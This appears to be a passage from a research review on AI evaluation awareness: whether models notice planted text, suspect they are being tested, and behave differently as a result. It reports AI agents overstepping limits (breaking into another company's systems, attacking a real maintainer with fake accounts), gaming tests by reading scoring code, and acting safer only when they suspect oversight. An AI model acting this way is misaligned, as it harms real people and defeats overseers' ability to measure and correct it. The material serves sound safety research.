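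Some of Qwen's reports of injected thoughts probably came from a general tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one of the better settings, the same injections also made it say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It still said yes to the question about injected thoughts more often than to the others.

Lederman and Mahowald also tried changing the assistant's earlier reply from "Ok." to an unrelated word such as "Bread." When there was no injection, the stray word did not lead either model to report an injected thought. The models might still have noticed the change, since they were not asked whether anyone had altered the text. But the result suggests that a visible oddity in a conversation doesn't by itself trigger this kind of report.

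Results from other experiments differ on how common the ability is. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports no successful case in 400 trials on one of the same models. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. The post mentions layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald got their best results for Llama at layer 30 and only 4.3% at layer 70.

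Prompt wording also affects what a model reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters nearly always denied an injection, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of it, which faded before the output. First giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms. A model that reports noticing nothing may therefore still have registered something internally.

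If models detect planted text in a similar way, a model could correctly detect that a history isn't its own but give the wrong explanation. That would be another reason to doubt the cues models cite. But these experiments changed the models' activations directly, and nobody has shown that unfamiliar text triggers the same detection mechanism.

### Refusal can imitate recognition

Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it report fewer injected concepts, but also raise fewer false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues disabled the internal direction behind refusal in Gemma 3 27B. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. They suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides a real ability to detect them.

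Refusal can also make a model appear to recognise its own text. Once refusal was disabled, the models Nguyen and colleagues tested could hardly tell planted harmful answers from their own.

Even with refusal intact, the ten open-weight models in that study were poor judges of whether they had intended an answer. On prompts where the planted opening changed whether the model refused, they labelled an average of 25.3% of the planted answers as intended. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters labelled planted answers as intended about as often as their own answers, or more often.

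The researchers also planted harmless openings unrelated to the request. Two Qwen models that had often disowned harmful planted answers now barely distinguished planted answers from their own. Two Gemma models still distinguished them at least as well as before. So disowning an answer reflects recognition and disapproval to different degrees in different model families.

Training models to give better answers didn't produce general recognition either. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to say correctly whether they had meant an answer, and the six larger ones all improved. None of the nine got better at saying whether anyone had tampered with the answer, and those that could tell the difference beforehand got worse. The training seems to have taught them to answer one question, with little effect on their ability to recognise planted text.

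### From short answers to agent runs

The evidence from model internals comes mostly from models much less capable than current ones. The detailed work on entropy and the cache swap used Llama-3.1-70B, and the most capable model in any of these experiments was Claude Opus 4.1. In the open models, self-recognition increased with size and further training, so newer models may be better at it. But outside researchers can't check this in closed models, because the experiments need access to activations.

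The tasks were also short, with planted text of a few words or sentences. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that agent runs mix a model's own messages with large amounts of outside text, such as command output and retrieved files. They say they don't know how alternating between the two affects recognition. A folder listing full of unfamiliar names would probably raise a model's surprise even in a run it had produced itself, so the extra surprise from a foreign message might be hard to pick out.

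Missing hidden reasoning adds another difficulty. After a folder listing, a recent model may reason before it settles on a command. If the history goes straight to a deletion command, the model could fail to recognise that command as its own, even if it would have chosen the same one.

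## From noticing foreign text to suspecting a test

Recognising that text was inserted into its history doesn't show a model why the text is there. One explanation is a test. How likely that is depends on how often foreign text appears in tests compared with ordinary work.

### Ordinary reasons for foreign text

In real use, a model may find assistant messages it didn't write for several reasons:

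- Another model wrote the earlier turns. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5, for example, passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the share at roughly 5% of ordinary queries.
- The scaffold replaced older steps with a summary. A cheaper model may have written it, and even a summary by the same model lacks the original wording and reasoning.
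- One agent handed the task to another. A planning agent might pass its record to an agent that runs the commands, and the program connecting them might label every message as the assistant's.
- Someone edited the transcript. A user might correct a draft in place, or a company might strip out personal data before storing the conversation.

Editing can also be a safety measure. Wang and colleagues note that AI control methods, which aim to make even an untrustworthy model safe to use, often edit, replace or resample the model's output. If a monitor replaced an agent's command with a safer one during real work, the agent would be wrong to conclude from the change in its history that the work was staged.

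A model that recognises a prefill attack has good reason to be suspicious, but of the user rather than of an evaluator.

### A worked illustration

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which foreign text should change a model's mind. In terms of odds:

P(T | F) / P(R | F) = [P(T) / P(R)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | R)]

T means the session is a test, R means it is real, and F means it contains foreign text. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely a test is to contain foreign text as a real session is.

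As an invented example, suppose that 2% of sessions are tests, and that foreign text occurs in 60% of tests and 5% of real sessions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. Suppose also that, among sessions with foreign text, an implausible detail, such as a backup dated next week, appears in 50% of tests and 5% of real sessions. The table applies these rates to 100,000 sessions. Its last row covers sessions with both foreign text and the detail. The probability in that row would be the same for any two rates of the detail with a ratio of ten.

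| Sessions | Tests | Real | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| With foreign text | 1,200 | 4,900 | about 20% |
| With foreign text and the implausible detail | 600 | 245 | about 71% |

A model that assumed every session with foreign text was a test would be wrong four times out of five. Even with the implausible date, the chance that the customer's backup was real would be more than one in four.

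Nobody appears to have measured any of the four inputs: the share of sessions that are tests, the rate of foreign text in tests, its rate in real sessions, and the ratio for implausible details. The 5% estimate for Fable matches the invented rate only by coincidence. It comes from one commentator, applies to queries rather than sessions, and covers only one of the reasons for foreign text. Providers could count model switches in their logs, but edits would be harder to count because customers often make them before sending the text.

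The probability that a session containing foreign text is a test depends heavily on the share of all sessions that are tests. Foreign text would raise the probability to 92% if half of all sessions were tests, but only to about 1% if one in a thousand were. Before release, most of a model's agent sessions may well be tests, and the model has no sure way to determine whether its developer has released it.

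The illustration also assumes that the model detects all foreign text and never mistakes its own text for foreign. If it instead detected half of the foreign histories and wrongly flagged 5% of its own, the probability of a test after a flag would fall from 20% to about 8%, because about two thirds of the real sessions it flagged would contain no foreign text. A low false-positive rate therefore matters a great deal, and Opus 4.5's rate of zero on harmless questions may not hold in long agent runs.

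A model could also count the same evidence twice. If it decides a history is foreign because of the backup dated next week, it shouldn't then count the date as further evidence of a test. The factor of ten applies only if the model had other grounds for calling the text foreign.

Models can be much less careful in drawing conclusions than Bayes' rule requires. Mythos 5, for example, treated a CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the maintainer was simulated.

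### How well models tell tests from real use

According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models, when asked, can tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance. Later work has looked at what makes a transcript recognisable as a test.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared ordinary ChatGPT conversations with standard tests and with replayed conversations. For a replay, they kept a real conversation up to a user's message and had the model write a new reply. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in all three groups. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test.

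The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone oversees or grades it).

| Source of transcripts | Called a test when asked (%) | Mentioned an alignment evaluation (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
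| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-bench | 100.00 | 0.00 | 29.06 |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93 | 0.00 | 1.46 |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every standard test, but its explanations mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms were largely real conversations in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. If 2% of sessions were tests, only about 27% of the sessions it flagged would be tests, so even this detector could not establish with certainty that a single session was a test.

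The replayed conversations looked almost exactly as natural as the real ones, but GPT-5.2 itself had written the earlier assistant turns. The result shows that realistic context can keep suspicion low when the history is the model's own. The comparison did not test histories written by another model.

The kind of task can reveal a test even when the setting looks real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of suspicion, the task and the setting, by comparing three sets of transcripts. The first contains real coding sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second recreates the same tasks in a test environment, where a language model played the user and invented the tool output. The third uses the same test environment but gives the agent an opportunity to sabotage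 AI safety research.

When three Claude models compared a real session with a recreated ordinary task, the best picked out the test 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes. Improving the tool output can't remove that clue. The disk-space agent might likewise suspect a test because its history contains a serious breach, whether or not it thinks it wrote that history.

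### An accidental comparison of authors

The AISI experiment also varied who wrote the transcripts, although this was not its purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assistant messages in all the real sessions, while each model being questioned wrote its own test transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 therefore saw another model's writing in the real sessions and their own in the tests.

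In one part of the experiment, the researchers loaded a transcript into the model's context as its own past and asked whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The models answered yes about as often for real sessions as for recreations of the same tasks. If these models took foreign authorship as a strong sign of a test, the two Opus models should have answered yes more often for the real sessions.

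This is weak evidence against a strong link. Invented tool output may have made the recreated sessions look more suspicious, which could have cancelled out an effect of authorship. The two Opus models may also have found Sonnet 4.5's messages familiar, because the same company trained all three. The researchers didn't ask the models who wrote the transcripts, so there is no way to tell whether the models noticed any foreign text.

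### The latest figure

Models have since become much more likely to consider that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. However, a model can consider this possibility without believing it. Souly and colleagues had found that earlier models often mentioned a possible test, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the task were real.

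The rate in tests also means little without the rate in real work for comparison. And at 96%, it has almost no room to rise. To find out whether foreign text adds to this model's suspicion, researchers would have to measure how confident the model is that it is being tested, rather than whether it mentions the possibility.

### Stated reasoning, direct questions and internal probes

Researchers most commonly look for evaluation awareness by having a language model search the tested model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. Awareness expressed in such remarks is called verbalised. Researchers can also ask the tested model after the task whether it thought it was being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its activations.

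Asking a model whether it is being tested can show what it is able to recognise, but the question itself raises the possibility of a test. A model that answers yes may not have thought about it while working. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test avoids that problem, but it can miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing about it.

A comparison of two Claude models shows how far the methods can diverge. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI results, published in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, on how often each model identified evaluations:

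| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5 | 45.5 |
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0 | 2.3 |

When asked, the newer model identified more than three times as many evaluations as the older one, but an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four fifths.

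Souly and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern one generation earlier. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1%, yet Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at picking out the sabotage tests when asked. The count apparently also included remarks about social engineering, where someone manipulates the model into doing harm, so it doesn't measure suspicion of a test alone. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its hidden reasoning, so its score of zero is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

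These problems are part of a wider decline in overseers' ability to monitor AI agents. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### A model trained to recognise tests silently

For an ordinary model, researchers can't check whether silence hides recognition, because they have no independent record of what the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a record with a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a trait they want to study. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and worked in three steps:

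1. They trained it on 164,470 fictional documents about a company whose "X100" models put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
2. They collected its responses to benchmark questions and real chats, and had another model remove remarks about evaluation and about the sign from the reasoning.
3. They trained it to imitate and prefer the edited responses. The sign stayed in the final answer, but the reasoning no longer explained it.

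The researchers then treated the sign as a label for test recognition. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the original Qwen's output mentioned that the question was a test question in 34.5% of cases. When the trained model was told that it was an X100, its output mentioned this in only 17.0% of cases but included the sign in 99.7%. The sign depended on more than the format of the question. When the researchers told the trained model that it was not being evaluated, it printed the sign in less than 1% of answers on each of the 14 datasets with reported results for this condition.

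The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, which look for a particular direction in the activations, and 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words. They also used a copy of Qwen trained to answer questions about activations. At the most informative position, the best version of each method had a median AUROC across four datasets of 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the translation method and 0.63 for the Qwen copy, where 0.5 is chance. All three were near chance on at least one dataset, so none was a dependable detector.

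This experiment shows that a model can signal recognition in its output with little mention of it in its reasoning, but not how often ordinary models do so. The sign mostly followed exam-like questions. It correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (0.42), but slightly negatively with its remarks about being probed for bad behaviour (−0.09). If the sign is partly a habit triggered by exam formats, a probe could detect real suspicion and still fail to predict the sign.

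The method also worked badly on agent benchmarks. Even when the researchers told the model it was being evaluated, it printed the sign in only 6.3% of answers on one benchmark and 0.4% on another. They attribute this to the difference between tool-using tasks and the benchmark questions in its training. Agent tests that use synthetic histories therefore still lack a reliable label for checking a probe.

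Developers nevertheless use internal readings in their assessments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

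The 43% may understate how often the model recognised a test, because a score between 2 and 5 could mean that awareness was present but unconnected to anything the model did. cheema complains that the published results leave this unclear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### No direct experiment on the link

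No known experiment has varied only who wrote the conversation history and measured whether the model becomes more suspicious of a test. The claim that noticing foreign text leads a model to suspect a test is therefore an inference.

The main experiments on authorship don't show whether noticing foreign text leads a model to suspect a test. Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written a text, but didn't ask whether they were being tested. Asvin G. and Lindsey told their model at the start that it was taking part in a scientific experiment, so it didn't have to infer this. There is better evidence that a model can suspect a test without noticing foreign text, since Opus 4.5 sometimes attributed its suspicion to a high-stakes question and overlooked the planted answer.

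Comparing models also can't show whether noticing replaced messages leads a model to suspect a test. Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 both at spotting replaced messages and at identifying evaluations when asked, but a more capable model might improve at both without inferring one from the other. Within a single run, a model could also suspect a test first, because a file's date looks wrong, and then decide that its history must be scripted.

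A direct experiment could start from saved runs on ordinary tasks. Researchers would have another model reword the assistant's messages, leaving the instructions, actions and tool output unchanged, and then ask the tested model how likely it is that the session is a test. In another condition, they could add a believable note that another model had handled the earlier steps. If foreign text raises suspicion because the model has no innocent explanation for it, the note should reduce the suspicion.

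## How suspecting a test changes unsafe-action rates

An agent that suspects a test may act more carefully than it would in real work, less carefully, or just the same. Safety tests usually report a single unsafe-action rate, the share of runs in which the agent takes a harmful or unauthorised action. That figure mixes runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't:

measured rate = s × (unsafe rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (unsafe rate when not suspicious)

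Here s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose the disk-space agent deletes a second backup in 2% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If s is 60%, the evaluator measures a rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, about half the 10% rate of an agent that never suspects a test. The table shows how the measured rate changes with s, and what happens if suspicion makes the agent less careful instead.

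| Runs with suspicion | Measured rate if suspicion makes the agent safer (2% against 10%) | Measured rate if suspicion makes it less safe (10% against 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| 96% | 2.3% | 9.7% |

In the middle column, a developer's new model could lower the measured unsafe-action rate from 8.4% to 3.6% just by suspecting tests more often, without being any safer.

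Knowing s, the share of runs in which the model suspected a test, isn't enough to work out the unsafe-action rate without suspicion. If an evaluator measures an unsafe-action rate of 5.2% and knows that the model suspected a test in 60% of runs, the rate in the other runs could be anywhere from 0 to 13%. It is 13% if the model never acted unsafely when suspicious (5.2% ÷ 0.4), and 0 if all the unsafe actions happened when it was suspicious. If the model was suspicious in 96% of runs, even a measured rate of 1% could mean a rate of 25% in the rest.

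### Why stated suspicion does not split the runs cleanly

An evaluator might search the model's reasoning for mentions of a test, remove the runs that contain them, and report the unsafe-action rate in the remaining runs. This gives the right answer only if the model did not suspect a test in the remaining runs and those runs otherwise resemble the ones removed.

The first condition fails when a model suspects a test without saying so. Suppose the disk-space agent suspects a test in 60% of runs but mentions it in only half of those. That leaves 70% of runs with no mention: 30% with silent suspicion, where it deletes the backup 2% of the time, and 40% without suspicion, where it does so 10% of the time. From these runs, the evaluator would calculate a deletion rate of 6.6%, when the true rate without suspicion is 10%.

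*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios of agent misconduct. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared internal and stated awareness in six open-weight models. In every model, a linear probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no awareness. The probe may have responded partly to differences in subject matter between the two sets of prompts, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that the models were hiding a suspicion.

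The second condition fails when suspicion is more common in some situations than in others. A strange or high-stakes scenario can make a model both suspicious and more likely to refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal. The inclination to refuse can also come first, with the model then mentioning a possible test as one of its reasons.

### Suspicion in the SayDo robot tests

The robot safety benchmark *SayDo*, from November 2026, shows how much the mix of situations can matter. Each of its eleven tasks pairs a harmless-sounding instruction with a hidden hazard, such as lighting a candle just below a cotton curtain. The study presents every task in six settings, from answering a chat question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated robot arm.

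DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24% of the 255 runs in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other 405. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 (25% against 38%) and Qwen3.8-27B (57% against 63%), also acted unsafely less often when they showed suspicion. However, DeepSeek's rates of suspicion and unsafe action both varied widely between settings.

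| Setting | Runs with stated suspicion (%) | Unsafe runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 61 | 2 |
| Chat as the robot | 43 | 1 |
| Image of the scene | 33 | 21 |
| Written plan of robot commands | 57 | 49 |
| Step-by-step control, text only | 9 | 48 |
| Step-by-step control, simulated arm | 29 | 80 |

DeepSeek was often suspicious in chat, where it almost never acted unsafely, and less often when it controlled the arm, where it usually acted unsafely. If suspicion had no effect within each setting, the mix of settings alone would produce unsafe-action rates of about 28% in suspicious runs and 37% in unsuspicious ones. This difference explains nearly two thirds of the observed gap between 24% and 39%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the same calculation explains the whole gap. The rest of DeepSeek's gap could be an effect of suspicion, but it could also arise because suspicion was more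 common in some tasks than in others.

The histories in this study were partly synthetic. Early versions of the benchmark presented the hazard immediately, and models often suspected a test. Each hazardous task now follows one or two ordinary tasks. In the simulator, the model carries out the ordinary tasks itself, while in the other settings the prompt describes them as already done. The settings therefore differ in who produced the history as well as in how the model controls the robot.

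### Experiments that change the suspicion

To find out whether a model's suspicion itself affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion while keeping the task the same. In 2025 they did this by changing the model's internal activity or by editing its written reasoning.

Anthropic reported a study of the first kind in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the design. Anthropic identified internal features, or patterns of activity, that had become much stronger during alignment training. Many represented fake or suspicious content, fiction or machine-generated text. When the researchers suppressed some of these features, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, moving closer to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, on both measures.

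This suggests that recognising tests had made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was. But the researchers chose features that had grown during alignment training, so suppressing them may also have weakened good behaviour that the training instilled. A feature for suspicious content could, for example, help a model recognise a fraudulent request from a real user.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, edited the model's written reasoning instead. They added or removed passages in which the model considered that it was being tested, then measured how often it took covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The model took covert actions less often with these passages added and more often with them removed. This design tests the effect of the words more directly, but the model didn't write the added passages,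 and inserting them could have had its own effect.

In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem looked for internal directions associated with stated test awareness and steered models along them. Donnelly and colleagues report that this steering changed safety-related behaviour, but that the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction measured on one model to another.

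Donnelly and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers knew in advance how recognising a test should change a model's behaviour. Hua and colleagues had trained the model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code during tests but not in deployment. Steering it to act as if it were deployed made it add them less often, even when the prompt still contained a sign of a test. This shows that steering can counteract test recognition in a model trained to act on it, but not how much ordinary models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

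In the steering experiments, the researchers changed the model's internal activations but not the conversation. Steered and unsteered runs had the same text, so a scripted history could not explain the difference between them.

### The disagreement of 2026

Two papers from 2026 have titles that seem to contradict each other: *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff).

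| | Aranguri and Bloom | Knecht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | Models that mention a test often behave more safely | Inserting or removing mentions of a test has at most small effects on answers |
| Evidence on cause | In Kimi K2.5, the sentence about a test itself shifted compliance with harmful requests | Direct edits to the reasoning |
| Text the model did not write | None in the comparison of spontaneous mentions | The inserted mentions |

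The main findings are compatible, since mentions of a test could accompany safe behaviour without causing it. The Kimi K2.5 result is harder to reconcile with the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found. Aranguri and Bloom got the Kimi K2.5 result by comparing continuations of the model's reasoning from just before the sentence about a test with continuations from just after it.

According to Donnelly and colleagues, *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) found that what a model learns about tests in training may make it behave more safely, even when it never mentions being tested. Deleting every mention of a test from the model's reasoning would not remove this effect.

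### What could reconcile the results

One possibility is that a mention of a test is mostly a symptom of an internal state that also affects behaviour. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested this in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They worked in three steps:

1. They compared the activity of individual neurons in sentences where the model mentioned a test with the activity in the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked the neurons by the difference.
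2. They held the top neurons at their average value from the rest of the reasoning while the model answered new prompts. Fixing 5,000 neurons brought mentions of a test down to at most 1.4% of responses in QwQ-32B and the other models they tested, from between 12.6% and 51.8%.
3. They measured how often QwQ-32B still refused harmful requests, and how much of the change was due to the missing mentions.

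Refusals fell, but the loss of written mentions of a test explained only 4–10% of the decrease. Refusals also fell in responses that didn't mention a test. The researchers then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output along the model's internal refusal direction. This undid about half of the decrease, although mentions of a test remained rare.

The same neurons therefore seem to contribute to both test awareness and refusal. One of them makes the words "probe", "test" and "careful" more likely. These results would explain why editing sentences might have little effect in one experiment while steering has a large effect in another. They also weaken the steering evidence from 2025, because an intervention meant to remove suspicion may have reduced the model's tendency to refuse. The prompts in this study came from standard benchmarks and the model wrote all of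 its own reasoning, so its history was not synthetic.

Removing a sentence may also have little effect because the model writes it again. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, used the cut-and-continue method on Qwen3-32B, restarting the model just before it mentioned a test. It produced the same kind of suspicion again in 66% of continuations, often in the next sentence. In such a model, runs with and without the sentence soon look alike, so comparing them would show almost no effect even if suspicion affected the model's behavior.

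The same study points to another explanation, that models can suspect different kinds of tests. Zhuang and Aranguri gave each of 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B 500 times and sorted the responses by what the model thought the user was testing. It might suspect a test of its capabilities, such as whether it could follow detailed instructions, or of its safety, such as whether it would refuse.

| What the model suspected | Responses | Refused (%) |
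|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7 |
| Test of capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6 |
| Test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8 |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1 |
| A test of unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2 |

Refusals were more than twice as common in responses that showed suspicion of a safety test as in responses that showed no suspicion, but only slightly more common in those that showed suspicion of a capability test. These are correlations, and some requests prompted more suspicion than others. But the difference between the two kinds of suspicion remains when each request counts equally, at 49% against 74%.

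The researchers also took reasoning in which the model had not suspected a test and inserted a synthetic sentence suggesting one. Compliance differed by 21.9 percentage points depending on whether the sentence described a test of following complex instructions or a test of the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about which sentence led to more compliance, so the result supports only the claim that the kind of suspicion matters.

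Two studies could report the same overall rate of test awareness but find opposite effects on behaviour if the models in one mostly suspected capability tests and those in the other mostly suspected safety tests. Nobody appears to have checked whether this explains why Aranguri and Bloom's findings disagree with those of Knecht and colleagues.

### When suspicion makes an agent less careful

A model that thinks it is in a capability test may conclude that success is what counts. In one SayDo run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was told to prepare a solution by pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas. It recognised the danger, suspected a test and considered that refusing might be the right answer. It then reasoned, "But the eval probably wants the pour done," and poured the bleach.

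A similar pattern appeared in a September 2026 reproduction of a real security breach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test broke out of their intended environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum and colleagues rebuilt simplified versions of four steps of the incident and ran several other models in them, 64 times per step.

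In the first step, the agent had to fill in missing blood test results from online files, but had no internet access. In all 64 runs, GLM 5.2 tried to trick an internal server into fetching data for it. In one run, it took the broken network proxy as a sign that it was in a constructed benchmark, which encouraged it to try more inventive attacks outside the scope of its task.

The agents most often suspected they were being tested on whether they would invent data when a task was impossible. GLM 5.2 expressed concern about inventing data in 47 of the 64 runs, but had reservations about hacking in only two, and hacked anyway in both. The researchers regard the first figure as evidence that the model wasn't unethical in general. It could also mean that the model was careful only about the behaviour it thought someone was scoring.

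In the second step, the misbehaviour under study was asking other agents for help through shared storage. In some runs, the agent found a weakness in the test software, downloaded the source code and read how the scoring worked. It inferred that asking for help would raise its score and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. The researchers excluded these runs because the agent was doing what it thought the test rewarded.

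Slocum and colleagues don't think awareness of a test was the main cause of the misbehaviour. The rate of attempted cheating was close to 100% in the first and fourth steps, so suspicion could hardly have raised it further, and the study had no comparison in which the agents suspected nothing. Each agent's history came from its own actions from the beginning of the run, rather than being synthetic, although the researchers planted notes from imaginary agents in the shared storage.

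The original incident also shows that a model can correctly identify a test and still cause real harm. OpenAI's agents identified their task as a well-known hacking test, but the servers they broke into belonged to another company and weren't part of the test.

### Mythos 5 and the people it called simulated

In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its malicious code. To investigate whether the model attacked because it believed its targets weren't real, Järviniemi and colleagues returned it to the moment before it submitted the code and changed the information it had.

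The researchers created a synthetic history by replacing the earlier steps of the original run with a summary, from which the model would continue. The summary mistakenly called real people "personas" and described parts of the environment as simulated, so the researchers first made its wording neutral. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. A language model generated fake replies to all later tool calls, so nobody was harmed.

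With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Evidence against a simulation changed the model's answers to a direct question but not its actions. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, that evidence should have made it attack less. Its answers may not match what it believed during the task, but the result suggests that the claim of simulation was more an excuse for the attack than its cause. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. The model's invalid arguments always favoured continuing, and it called the maintainer simulated more often the longer it worked.

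Some of these arguments were circular. For example, Mythos 5 reasoned that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. It also took the fact that independent sources agreed on dates as a sign of a well-made simulation, although real records would normally agree too.

Most of the other models in this experiment also often attacked while saying, when asked, that someone would be harmed. They continued from a summary of Mythos 5's run as if it were their own, and the study doesn't show whether that affected them.

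### Two kinds of awareness in one test

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. These runs also began from a synthetic history, an invented summary of failed attempts. In 60% of runs, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

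The researchers distinguish two beliefs that could distort these rates. A model that thinks its environment is simulated may attack more than it would in reality because it expects no victims, while one that thinks someone is testing its alignment may attack less because it expects to be judged.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% unsafe-action rate may be higher than it would be in a real environment. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models considered this much more often and attacked much less, so their low rates may reflect better alignment or better recognition of the test. The overall rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the weighted average falls both when a model suspects a test in more runs and when its rate without suspicion is lower.

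### How to count runs in which the model suspects a simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the environment as simulated. They advise against excluding runs on the grounds that an attack on people the model describes as simulated isn't a real failure.

Their main reason is that models also make this claim where it is false. Mythos 5 made it about real people, and OpenAI found signs of it in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. A habit of calling inconvenient facts simulated would be dangerous in real work, and excusing it in tests would hide that danger. The habit can also mislead monitoring software. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look acceptable.

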